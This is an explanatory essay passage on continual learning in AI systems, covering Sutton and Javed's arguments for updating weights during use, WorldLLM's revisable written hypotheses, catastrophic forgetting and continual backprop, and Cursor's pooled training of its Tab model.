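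Sutton wants AI systems to learn while in use on a much larger scale. In 2025, he and David Silver, another reinforcement learning researcher, argued that AI was entering an "era of experience". Zhang and colleagues describe this as an era in which agents move beyond human expert demonstrations and learn from rewards that their environments return. They share this goal but note that many environments provide no such reward. A website may accept a form without showing whether the agent filled in each box correctly. They present their method as a bridge to that goal, and found that agents trained with it also did better after later reward training.

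Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed gave a fuller argument in 2026 in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital. They had an interest in the answer because they were there to discuss Oak Lab, the company they had founded to build systems that learn continually. They rely on Sutton's big world hypothesis, that nobody can teach a system everything in advance, partly because the world contains so many other minds. They say artificial training data doesn't remove the problem, because people have to decide what data to generate.

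One of the interviewers objected that some self-driving cars learned mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had probably corrected the simulation many times after comparing it with real roads. Developers correct language models in a similar way. They notice that a model gets something wrong, change its training, and release a new version, so information about its errors reaches the weights through people. Javed would rather have the agent learn its own simulation and correct it from experience.

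When the interviewer mentioned that chatbots save notes about their users and learn in context, Sutton answered that "their weights never change". Javed granted that new context changes a model's state and therefore its next prediction. Sutton insisted on the weights because he thinks training them is how a model forms new concepts, and he doesn't want that to happen only once.

Amayuelas and colleagues also require learning to outlast the context, but not to take place in the weights. They describe WorldLLM, which keeps a written list of hypotheses about how its environment responds and revises the list after seeing what happens. It also uses its prediction errors to choose actions, and its weights never change. To test whether such a system has retained what it learned, they suggest erasing the context but keeping the stored notes, and then erasing both. If its predictions stay accurate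 after the first step and get worse after the second, the improvement came from the notes. They think notes are limited because a model can use them only by reading them back into a context of limited size.

Amayuelas and colleagues reject ordinary reward training as a substitute for learning in use, because it updates the weights between episodes. Earlier training may improve how a model acts, but it doesn't help the model revise a prediction about what it has just seen.

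Updating the weights after every event is difficult. Javed says that training a whole network on one new example damages much of what it had already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks this can be solved by giving each weight its own step size, so that most weights hardly move, and regularly adding new units with random weights, so that the network can keep forming new features. He and his colleagues have published an algorithm for the second part, called continual backprop. Javed doesn't think developers could simply apply these methods to an existing language model, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. Sutton hopes to get the methods working together within a couple of years, so updating large language models this way is still a research programme.

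The models in ordinary use in late 2026 generally have fixed weights, and developers replace or retrain them from time to time. The interview mentions two products from the code editor Cursor that come closer to continual learning: Tab, which suggests how to continue a piece of code, and Composer. As Javed understands it, Cursor collects data from a large number of Tab's users and updates the model on all of it at once. This is a fairly tight version of the loop that Kulveit and colleagues foresaw, in which developers train later versions of a model on its own interactions.

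Pooling the data avoids much of the forgetting, but it also separates each prediction from its outcome. Suppose a programmer rejects a suggestion because her company writes dates in an unusual order. Her rejection becomes one example among many thousands, and if most other users accept the same suggestion, the next version may be even more likely to make it. Javed complained about this, saying he wanted to teach his own version of the model without having to "fight with 100,000 other people".
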